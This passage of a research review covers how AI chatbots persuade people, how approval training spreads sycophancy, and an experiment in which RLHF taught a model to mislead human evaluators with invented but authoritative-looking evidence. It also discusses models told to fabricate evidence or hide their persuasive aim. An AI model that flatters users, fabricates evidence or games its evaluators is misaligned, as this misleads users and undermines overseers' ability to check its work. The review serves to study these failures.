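Hackenburg and colleagues then had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 with the information prompt and fewer than ten with the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. The researchers estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their experimental conditions.

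The prompts were randomly assigned, but the number of claims was not. The information prompt also asks for analogies, answers to common misconceptions and a logical case.

### Training a model to choose persuasive replies

The same experiments included training aimed directly at persuasion. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model that predicted how much a person's belief would change. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted change. This method filters a chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot itself, and it selects for changes of belief rather than approval.

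Using a reward model to choose replies raised the persuasive effect of two Llama models by 2.32 points, from 7.3. The smaller one, with only 8 billion parameters, became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added just 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance. For commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is because these models' replies vary less, which leaves less to choose from.

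The reward model also increased the number of claims, but not by enough to explain the gain. The Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would add about 0.35 points, or roughly a seventh of the 2.32-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from something else the reward model favoured, perhaps better-chosen claims or a more suitable tone.

### The cost in accuracy

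A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with the fact-checkers'. It gave 81% of the claims more than 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Most of the changes that made models more persuasive lowered that share:

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt for GPT-4o (March 2025) | Higher | 62%, against 78% with other prompts |
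| Information prompt for GPT-4.5, third experiment | Higher | 72%, against 82% with other prompts |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 pp | −12.5 pp |
| Reward model choosing the Llama models' replies | +2.32 pp | −2.2 pp |
| Llama models imitating persuasive conversations | No clear change | +4.9 pp |

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would raise the effect to 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. These conversations contained 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average one contained 5.6, with 16% inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, but also about 16 accurate ones instead of five.

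When researchers gave models the same conversational training, the larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate, so persuasion doesn't always come at the expense of accuracy.

There is also little sign that inaccuracy itself makes a model more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to invent evidence wherever that would work better than the truth, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims weren't associated with greater persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims. The errors are probably a by-product of the information prompt, which asks for facts that people are unlikely to know. A model that has to find 25 of them may run out of ones it can state accurately.

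In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford (2025) considers these results good news for human rationality, because models seem to persuade with evidence and argument instead of psychological tricks. He also expects people to stop trusting models that make things up. I find this second point less convincing, because nobody can check 25 claims during a nine-minute conversation, and people will lose trust in a model only if they discover its mistakes.

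### Taking facts away

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and forbade some of the chatbots to use facts and evidence. The chatbots' effect was about three times as large in Canada and Poland as in the US. According to Science in Poland, removing facts cut the effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

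The results for voting intentions were less consistent. In Canada, conversations with a chatbot that supported Pierre Poilievre raised his share of intended votes by 7.2 points when it could use facts and by 2.5 points when it couldn't. For Mark Carney, and for both candidates in Poland, the ban on facts made no statistically significant difference. This measure changes only when someone switches, so it may have missed smaller shifts.

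Besides lowering the number of claims, the ban changed how the models could argue. Stafford notes that the US prompts gave the models detailed instructions on making a respectful, argument-based case. If the other prompts were similar, a model barred from using facts lost much of what it was supposed to rely on.

In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when explicitly instructed to be truthful. This happens because a model may have more information about one side's case than the other's.

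### When asking for facts didn't help

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, copied the information prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues and found that it had no overall advantage over a plain request to persuade. They tested seven models on 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025. The two issues were a $15 federal minimum wage and whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

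Their main measure was the share of people who ended up on the model's side, compared with a placebo group. In August, the information prompt raised this share by 13.9 points on the minimum wage and 19.6 on tuition, while the plain prompt raised it by 13.3 and 21.0. The November results were similar. These averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
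|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 pp | 19.2 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 pp | 18.2 pp |
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 pp | 12.7 pp |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 pp | 15.6 pp |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small enough that chance could explain them, but the losses for the GPT models are harder to explain that way. GPT-5 did worse with the information prompt on both issues, whichever side it argued for.

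Part of the disagreement with Hackenburg and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. Chen and colleagues asked for opinions on a five-point scale but mainly reported whether people switched to the model's side. On the full scale, the information prompt was slightly ahead on both issues in both months, by 0.003 to 0.062 points. Each step on a five-point scale equals 25 points on a 0–100 scale, so these leads correspond to 0.1 to 1.6 points.

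Without the GPT models, the two sets of results are close. On the full scale, the other three models gained an average of about 2 points out of 100 from the information prompt in August and about 3 in November, compared with the 2.29 that Hackenburg and colleagues found. It's risky to drop models after seeing their results, but the calculation shows that most of the disagreement is about GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

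### Ten strategies found in the conversations

Chen and colleagues also looked for the strategies that persuasive conversations had in common, without starting from an existing list. They gave GPT-5 mini ten conversations from each of two conditions, such as GPT-5 with the plain prompt and GPT-5 with the information prompt. They told it how persuasive each condition had been and asked for three likely causes of the difference. They repeated this with further batches and asked which causes recurred. They did this for five pairs of conditions, then merged overlapping answers into ten strategies.

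GPT-5.2 then rated how prominent each strategy was in 4,790 conversations, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The table shows how much further people moved towards the model's position, on the five-point opinion scale, for each additional point in a strategy's rating:

| Strategy | Association with opinion change |
|---|---|
| Calls to action, such as contacting a politician | +0.379 |
| Rapport and affirmation | +0.121 |
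| Treating the discussion as joint problem-solving | +0.113 |
| Questions about the user's situation or priorities | +0.085 |
| Replies tailored to the user's claims | +0.082 |
| Appeals to morals and values | +0.043 |
| Concrete alternatives and compromises | +0.026 |
| Named sources, evidence and numbers | +0.007 |
| Hedging and tradeoffs | −0.117 |
| Argumentative framing | −0.334 |

Only the figure for sources and numbers is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chen and colleagues suggest this helps explain why the information prompt produced no overall gain.

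Nobody randomly assigned these strategies, and models may call for action mainly after people have already agreed. In one published example, the chatbot says "Great, glad we're on the same page!" before urging the user to contact their representatives.

The same problem affects any explanation of GPT-5's results. Its average rating for calls to action was 1.81 with the plain prompt and 1.20 with the information prompt. Multiplying that difference by 0.379 gives 0.23, close to the gap in persuasion between the two prompts (0.24 on the five-point scale). This could mean that calls to action made GPT-5 more persuasive with the plain prompt, or that GPT-5 persuaded more people with that prompt and so had more chances to call for action.

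Argumentative framing can't explain GPT-5's losses, because GPT-5 was less argumentative with the information prompt. It did hedge more, which fits the negative association for hedging. But when a research assistant checked 100 conversations, the human and model ratings of hedging correlated at only 0.11, so the hedging ratings aren't reliable.

The ratings for sources and numbers agreed much better with the human check (0.88), but they don't measure claim density. A conversation with five well-sourced statistics and one with 25 could both score 5. The average rating with the information prompt was already between 4.0 and 4.8, which left little room to detect a benefit from more claims. The association of 0.007 is therefore compatible with the 0.30 points per claim that Hackenburg and colleagues found.

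### Why the studies disagree

Chen and colleagues' main explanation is that they tested different models. This is probably right, but the company that made the models isn't the reason. In the earlier experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o (March 2025) and GPT-4.5 gained more from the information prompt than an older version of GPT-4o, also made by OpenAI.

The comparison prompts also differed. Hackenburg and colleagues changed only the persuasion strategy, whereas Chen and colleagues' plain prompt asked for concise replies in plain text and reminded the model that it needn't say everything at once. Their information prompt had none of these instructions, and it alone told the model to hide its aim of persuading the user. Chen and colleagues' comparison therefore can't separate the effect of facts from the effects of length, formatting and openness about that aim.

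Length may have mattered most for GPT-5. It wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation, about twice as many as Gemini 3 or Grok 4, and the survey moved participants on after 500 seconds. When the prompt didn't ask for concise replies, GPT-5 may have written more than people wanted to read. This is only a guess, because the published word counts don't separate the two prompts. It will be hard to check for GPT-4.1, because a technical fault left no record of its conversations.

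The choice of issues may matter too. Americans have argued about the minimum wage for years, so many participants had probably heard the main facts before. People rarely think about some of the 707 issues, and new information should help more on those.

Lin and colleagues' result is easier to reconcile with the others. Forbidding facts tests whether a model can persuade without them, while the information prompt tests whether asking for more helps. Facts could be necessary even if extra ones added nothing. Chen and colleagues also warn that a ban on facts might make a model worse at persuading in general. Their models named few sources with the plain prompt (average ratings between 1.5 and 2.3) but persuaded people about as well. Models can apparently persuade without many statistics if they are free to argue in other ways, though even these conversations contained some factual claims.

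The randomised comparisons suggest that asking a model for facts usually makes it somewhat more persuasive, though GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were clear exceptions. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the exceptions may now be different.

### Why many claims might persuade

Jillian Fisher, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Science News that it is an open question why reciting facts makes chatbots more persuasive but doesn't do the same for people. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people are so different, and cite experiments in which messages from human campaigners also worked better when they contained more information. In either case, a large number of claims could persuade someone in at least three ways.

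One possible explanation is that each claim persuades people a little. Someone who hears that a railway would create jobs, cut journey times and reduce emissions has three reasons to support it. Persuasion should then rise steadily with the number of claims, so at 0.30 points per claim, 20 more claims would add 6 points. False claims should work as well as true ones if the listener can't tell them apart, which fits the results on accuracy. Participants also said they had learned more from the conversations that persuaded more.

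Another possibility is that most claims do nothing, but a longer list is more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener. If each claim has a probability p of being that one, the chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of persuading the listener, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23% with five claims, 40% with ten and 72% with 25. Each extra claim adds less than the one before. A model that knew the listener well could make only the claim most likely to persuade them.

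The evidence on personalisation gives this explanation little support. Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving models the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some cases their age, party and education, added only 0.43 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages from earlier models were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. But knowing someone's age and party doesn't reveal which fact they have never heard, so a long list could still include it when personalisation fails.

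The number of claims could itself be persuasive. A listener who doesn't follow the details may reason that anyone with so much evidence probably has a strong case. This is the peripheral route of the elaboration likelihood model, and it would make weak or irrelevant claims nearly as useful as good ones. GPT-5's results count against a simple version of this idea. The information prompt raised its rating for sources and numbers from 1.8 to 4.8, but the model became much less persuasive.

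An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to read five claims, 20 claims, or five claims with a truthful note that 15 more support the same conclusion. If the number of claims itself persuades people, the note should work nearly as well as the full list. If the note doesn't work that well, a fourth group could see 20 short headings and choose which five claims to read. If one well-fitting claim is enough to persuade someone, this group's views should shift almost as much as those of people who read all 20, but they should shift less if every claim adds a little.

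Hackenburg and colleagues already have some relevant data, because they asked participants to explain in their own words any change in their views. If most people mention a single claim, and different people mention different ones, that would support the idea that a long list persuades because it is more likely to include the right claim for each listener. But people are often wrong about what changed their minds, so these answers couldn't replace the experiment.

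## The argument that approval training produces these techniques

Human writing contains every technique described so far, so a model could have learned all of them by imitation. The argument that approval training is responsible has four premises:

1. People's ratings respond to rhetoric as well as to accuracy and benefit.
2. Reward models learn that preference.
3. Optimisation amplifies it.
4. Developers did not intend the result.

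If the first three premises are true of a technique, approval training will make it more common. If the fourth is also true, the technique is a side effect rather than a design choice. The premises could hold for one technique and fail for another. For example, raters might reward confidence but not care about framing.

### What raters reward

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early test of whether style affects ratings. The researchers told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid those instructions from the annotators. They then checked 300 examples themselves and found that the annotators had overlooked more factual errors in the authoritative answers. The annotators also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness correlated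 with ratings of quality at 0.68, though this may partly be because good answers sound assertive.

Agreeing with the user also helps a reply win approval. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature influenced which reply people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favored truthful replies.

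The best objection is that agreement is often correct. If a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a rater should prefer the reply that agrees. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones in three datasets of human choices. The table shows how much more often the preferred reply was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, in percentage points:

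| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User made a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User made an invalid claim about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it comes from cases where agreeing was right. A model trained on these choices could still learn to agree more generally, because a single choice doesn't show whether the rater rewarded the agreement or the accuracy.

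Chatbot Arena is the clear exception. Its voters write their own prompts, so someone who behaved badly in a quarrel can vote for the model that takes their side. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that reward models are more sycophantic when trained on ratings from people who wrote the prompts than on ratings from independent raters. The large margin on invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in prompts, models and instructions.

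The first premise therefore has good support for confidence and some for agreement. It has less support for framing, since Cheng and colleagues found that preferred replies accepted the user's framing no more often than rejected ones did. None of these studies measured how raters respond to concession or claim density.

### What reward models learn

Reward models reproduce some of these preferences. Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model from Claude 2's training. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45% of the time.

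More recent reward models have similar faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five, including one that led a standard ranking. All five tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored it in 24–63% of cases. These figures cover only questions on which the same reward model had picked the right answer without the suggestion, so an inability to identify the right answer can't explain them.

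The results for length are more encouraging. The oldest of the five reward models favoured long answers, and the developers of several newer ones curated the training data to remove this preference. They overcorrected, so these models penalised long answers and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one.

These studies don't show whether reward models reproduce people's preferences or introduce different ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of replies rewritten to differ mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. It then compared people's choices with reward models' scores. On average, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with human preference (−0.12) but positively with preference from a strong reward model (0.36).

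The reward models may have learned this from weak patterns in their training data. When only one of two replies contained jargon, the original raters chose that reply 54.4% of the time. Good answers to technical questions often need technical terms, so a reward model could learn to treat jargon as a sign of quality even where it adds nothing. The reward models favoured sycophancy, however, about as often as people did.

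This is the best objection to the second premise, because it shows that a reward model can favour a technique that people don't. Approval training with such a reward model could then fill a chatbot's replies with jargon that raters would have marked down.

### How a small preference grows

The optimisation formula given earlier has an exact solution. The model that maximises it is

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

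where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. The optimal model starts from the probabilities of the starting model, π₀, and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reply's reward. The smaller β is, the faster that factor grows.

Suppose raters choose a reply that opens with a concession over an otherwise identical reply 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this means a reward gap of ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. When we compare the odds of the two kinds of reply, Z cancels out:

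odds after training = odds before × e^( ln 1.5 / β ) = odds before × 1.5^(1/β)

If the starting model opens 10% of its replies this way, the odds are 1 to 9. With β at 0.5, training multiplies them by 1.5², or 2.25, which gives 1 to 4, or 20% of replies. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the opening appears in roughly 87% of replies. Weaker preferences can grow a lot too:

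| Raters' preference for the opening | Share of replies at β = 0.5 | Share of replies at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 12% | 20% |
| 56 to 44 | 15% | 55% |
| 60 to 40 | 20% | 87% |

The middle row corresponds to the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature. A preference too weak to detect in a handful of comparisons could therefore become a habit that is obvious to every user.

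The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preference exactly, that this preference is the same for every prompt, that the opening doesn't change the reward for the rest of the reply, and that training reaches the optimum. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so readers can't look up a developer's published β in the table without knowing the scale of the rewards.

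Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result that doesn't require replies to be identical apart from the technique. At the optimum, a technique becomes more common for a given prompt exactly when replies that contain it have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than replies that don't. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so 0.5 and 0.1 become 2 and 10.) This average heavily weights the highest rewards, so a few agreeing replies with very high scores can make agreement more common even if agreeing replies usually score worse. The change is small when the starting model almost never or almost always uses the technique, unless the pressure is very strong.

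To measure how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions on which the user held a mistaken belief. For each question they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had a higher average reward than the corrections on about 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a simple form of optimisation. With more replies to choose from, agreement with the mistake became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others.

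This supports the mechanism, but it also means that optimisation should reduce agreement on most of the prompts tested. Whether a model becomes more sycophantic overall depends on whether the increases in agreement outweigh the decreases. In the experiment, a model gave in to users more often after RLHF than before it.

### When a rewarded technique doesn't spread

Other experiments show less amplification than the formula suggests. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude model, two kinds decreased.

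The evidence on confidence is also mixed. Hosking and colleagues noticed that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. Those models differed in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that RLHF made Llama 2 more assertive.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. The researchers trained a small Llama model with one of the reward models that had favoured direct wrong answers over hedged ones. The trained model expressed no more confidence than before. It became overconfident only when they added a penalty for long replies. The penalty also made its answers to open-ended trivia questions less accurate. The researchers think penalising length pushed the training towards other features that the reward model favoured.

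Their β was 0.02. At that value, the formula would multiply the odds of an opening that raters prefer 60 to 40 by 1.5⁵⁰, or more than 600 million. A run of 600 training steps is unlikely to get near that optimum. The table above therefore shows how much optimisation could amplify a preference, and real training may stop much earlier.

The result also complicates attempts to remove a technique. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop agreement with false beliefs from growing. In the concession example, the equivalent penalty would be ln 1.5, which cancels the reward gap. But if the reward model also favours confidence, a model that can no longer gain from conceding might sound more certain instead.

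### One model at several stages

If optimisation for approval is the main cause, a model should change most at that stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this with three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. They gave every copy three tests of sycophancy. The one closest to this report's subject is the ELEPHANT benchmark, and the table shows the average percentage of replies that validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted the user's framing:

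| Model | After pretraining | After demonstrations | After preference tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Almost all of the increase had happened by the end of training on demonstrations. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons across the three models and three tests, by an average of 4.2 points. The biggest jump in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions came after preference tuning, when the developers rewarded answers that a computer could check. These results are the strongest objection to the third premise, though they come from small models and may not apply to large commercial ones.

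Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, came to a different conclusion about OLMo 3. They asked it multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". It gave up 12% of its correct answers after training on demonstrations and 32% after preference tuning. Yang and colleagues had used different questions and longer challenges that escalated to citations. These made the model give in 60.5% of the time before preference tuning, and preference tuning raised that rate by only 3.3 points.

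The two studies differ more on the size of the change than on its direction. In both, OLMo 3 gave in more often after preference tuning and Tülu 3 gave in slightly less often. Three of the four increases in Yang and colleagues' comparisons were also in OLMo 3, so something about its preference data probably matters.

Blank and colleagues identified a likely reason. For nearly half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the developers labelled a reply from a large Qwen model as preferred and a reply from a tiny one as rejected, without anyone judging which was better. They assumed the large model would usually write the better reply, but it was also 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to abandon a correct answer under pressure. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the labels reduced this to 0.6%.

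The pairs contained no visible examples of the behaviour. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples in the full preference dataset showed a user correcting a fact, and in those the user was usually asking for something the model had missed. OLMo 3 seems to have learned the behaviour from many small differences between the two Qwen models' ordinary replies.

The labels used in this preference tuning recorded which model wrote a reply, not whether anyone liked it. An increase at the preference-tuning stage is therefore not enough to show that people's preferences caused it.

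### Imitation of human text and of a house style

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that models pick up different techniques at different stages of training. Their pretrained models already accepted the assumptions in users' statements at high rates, and later training changed this fairly little in most cases. Imitation of human text is therefore a good explanation for this kind of framing, since people usually answer the question they were asked, and a model that continues human text will tend to do the same.

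Imitation of ordinary online advice can't fully explain the models' techniques, though. Poungpeth and colleagues found that no model's mix of techniques closely matched that of the Reddit commenters. Qwen3 came nearest, probably because it relied more on emotional support, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was furthest away. Pretraining text also includes textbooks and manuals, which explain more and sympathise less than Reddit commenters, but a model has to learn from somewhere that a chatbot should sound more like a manual than a Reddit commenter.

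Training on demonstrations can teach a model to validate emotions and give advice indirectly. Both techniques increased sharply at this stage in all three of Yang and colleagues' models. A company that pays people to write warm, encouraging sample answers will get a warm, encouraging chatbot, even if no rater compares two of its replies. Yang and colleagues' models were also trained on between seven and 43 times as many demonstrations as preference examples.

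To trace sycophancy to particular training data, Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that was associated with agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly different training examples matched it. For every model, the four datasets with the highest scores were all demonstrations. Their text tended to be subjective and cheerful, with words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun". This is suggestive, but the researchers did not retrain the models without those datasets to see whether sycophancy decreased.

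Part of the original argument could still hold, because commercial chatbots wrote many of these demonstrations, and their developers had already trained them on preferences. A small model could therefore learn by imitation a habit that a larger one had learned through approval. Yang and colleagues can't rule this out. In a preliminary check, text from a public dataset of human preferences matched the agreement direction less than either the demonstrations or the preference data did, as would be expected if model-written text carried more of the habit.

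### Feedback from other models

AI judges can favour techniques that human raters don't. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three commercial models from 2024 and 2025 chose the more sycophantic reply about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Training on judgments like these could increase sycophancy even if human raters were indifferent to it.

The judge's instructions can have the same effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony criteria rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and the supportiveness criteria penalised replies that challenged the user's position.

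For each of 20 values, the researchers then trained some copies of a small Llama model on criteria that emphasised the value and others on criteria that emphasised its opposite. The copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test conversations, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show the opposites. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause the problem. With 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions, so the experiment shows that the mechanism is possible but provides little evidence of how common it is.

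### What developers intended

Published guidelines give some support to the fourth premise. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI told them not to flatter users, agree with them all the time, or steer them towards the models' own agenda, for example by selective emphasis. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that in October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including honesty and human agency, and retired much of the detailed guidance on style.

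Anthropic's constitution for Claude likewise discourages flattery and manipulation, but a written rule doesn't guarantee that training will follow it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Google's model Gemma choose between replies using the constitution as a guide, then fitted a reward model to those choices. The reward model still rewarded sycophancy. Anthropic may get better results with its own models and methods, but the experiment shows how developers could inadvertently reward a technique their guidelines reject.

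The best objection is that the guidelines also call for some persuasive techniques. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to persuade people with evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion. Claude may also choose what to emphasise and frame things compassionately, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone. If Claude tells a grieving pet owner that hindsight makes the warning signs look clearer than they were, it is framing the matter as Anthropic intended.

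Differences between developers' models don't show which explanation is right. The constitution could explain Claude Sonnet 4's heavy use of logic and evidence in the audit of everyday replies, though Anthropic released that model before publishing the current text. Demonstrations written by people who like careful arguments, or raters who prefer them, could also explain it. Qwen3's encouragement could come from any of the same sources. The habits could also depend on what a company adds after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching user profile before a question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of seven points across 14 models.

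The claim that developers didn't intend a technique may mean that nobody designed it, which is often plausible. A chatbot can develop a habit of opening with a compliment without anyone at the company deciding that it should. The claim may also mean that nobody chose the incentive that produced the habit, which is much harder to believe, because someone decided who would rate the replies, what the instructions would say and how strongly to optimise for the ratings. OpenAI didn't ask for flattery when it added a reward based on users' thumbs up to GPT-4o, but it did choose to reward what users liked.

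Yang and colleagues also argue that blaming sycophancy on human preferences makes it look like the users' fault, although developers select the training data and may profit when people use an agreeable chatbot more. Their evidence that demonstrations matter more than preferences strengthens this point, because a company has more control over the answers it trains a model to imitate than over the ratings people give.

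What developers know also matters. A company that learns only after releasing a chatbot that its reward model favors confident wrong answers can fairly call the chatbot's overconfidence unintended. If it then trains the next version with the same reward model and doesn't try to correct the problem, it has accepted the overconfidence, even if it would have preferred to avoid it.

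## Experiments that trained models on approval

Researchers can test the causal argument directly by training a model on approval and comparing it with the original. They have done this with paid evaluators, simulated users and real users. The results depend heavily on whether the people or models giving approval can check what they are approving.

### Evaluators judging answers about a story

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment with annotator feedback in 2024, using models that are now long out of date. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, to choose between two answers to a question about a story and argue for its choice. They first trained it to imitate 531 sample answers, then optimised it by reinforcement learning against one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the general one on votes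 from Chatbot Arena.

Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers from before and after this training without knowing which were which. They could consult the story and earned twice as much for a correct verdict. But they had only three minutes per answer, and a typical story takes about 15 minutes to read.

| Change during training | General reward model | Task-specific reward model |
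|---|---|---|
| Answers that evaluators approved | Up 9.4 points | Up 6.0 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

Training with either reward model barely changed the share of correct answers, so the model had mostly become better at getting wrong answers approved. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were less accurate than chance. About three-quarters of the evaluators made more mistakes after the model's training than before it, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

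Training changed the model's arguments in ways that made errors harder to spot. Both the starting model and the trained model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more relevant and looked more authoritative. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because the "statement and statistics" in the argument seemed to support it. The trained model also quoted real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. It defended the same answer throughout, whereas the starting model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Part of this change is better writing, since a consistent argument is an improvement whether or not its conclusion is true.

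A parallel experiment with computer programs had a similar outcome, with more approval but hardly any more correct programs.

Wen and colleagues also trained versions that earned a reward only for correct output. These versions became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the story questions, evaluators often said they were unsure, because the training had not made the explanations convincing. Comparing these versions with the ones trained on approval comes close to separating the effect of approval from the effect of further training in general.

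### The missing story

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll planned to build on this experiment but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The ICLR conference also published the original paper.

The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without the story, so they could score how convincing an argument sounded but not whether it matched the story. The model in training received only the first few hundred tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether these shortened stories contained enough information to settle the question, and it found that 86–88% did not, which left the model in training with little to learn except how to sound right.

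When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained models also gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The researchers then gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training, switched to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

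In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the other changes but shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement required the full story. In the original setup, accuracy had fallen slightly as the reward rose. It did not fall in this run, so the earlier fall must also have depended on the older model or on how the researchers prompted it. They did not test these two changes separately.

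The researchers repaired only the version with the general reward model. They did not retrain the version with the task-specific reward or the programming models, partly because each run used eight expensive processors for about three days. They also did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether people would accept more wrong answers from the repaired model.

Wen's team replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article, and that judges in earlier research had also worked without the full story. They added that training software commonly shortens long texts, and they stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended. Chandna and colleagues counter that the earlier judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the original paper didn't mention that stories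 were shortened or missing.

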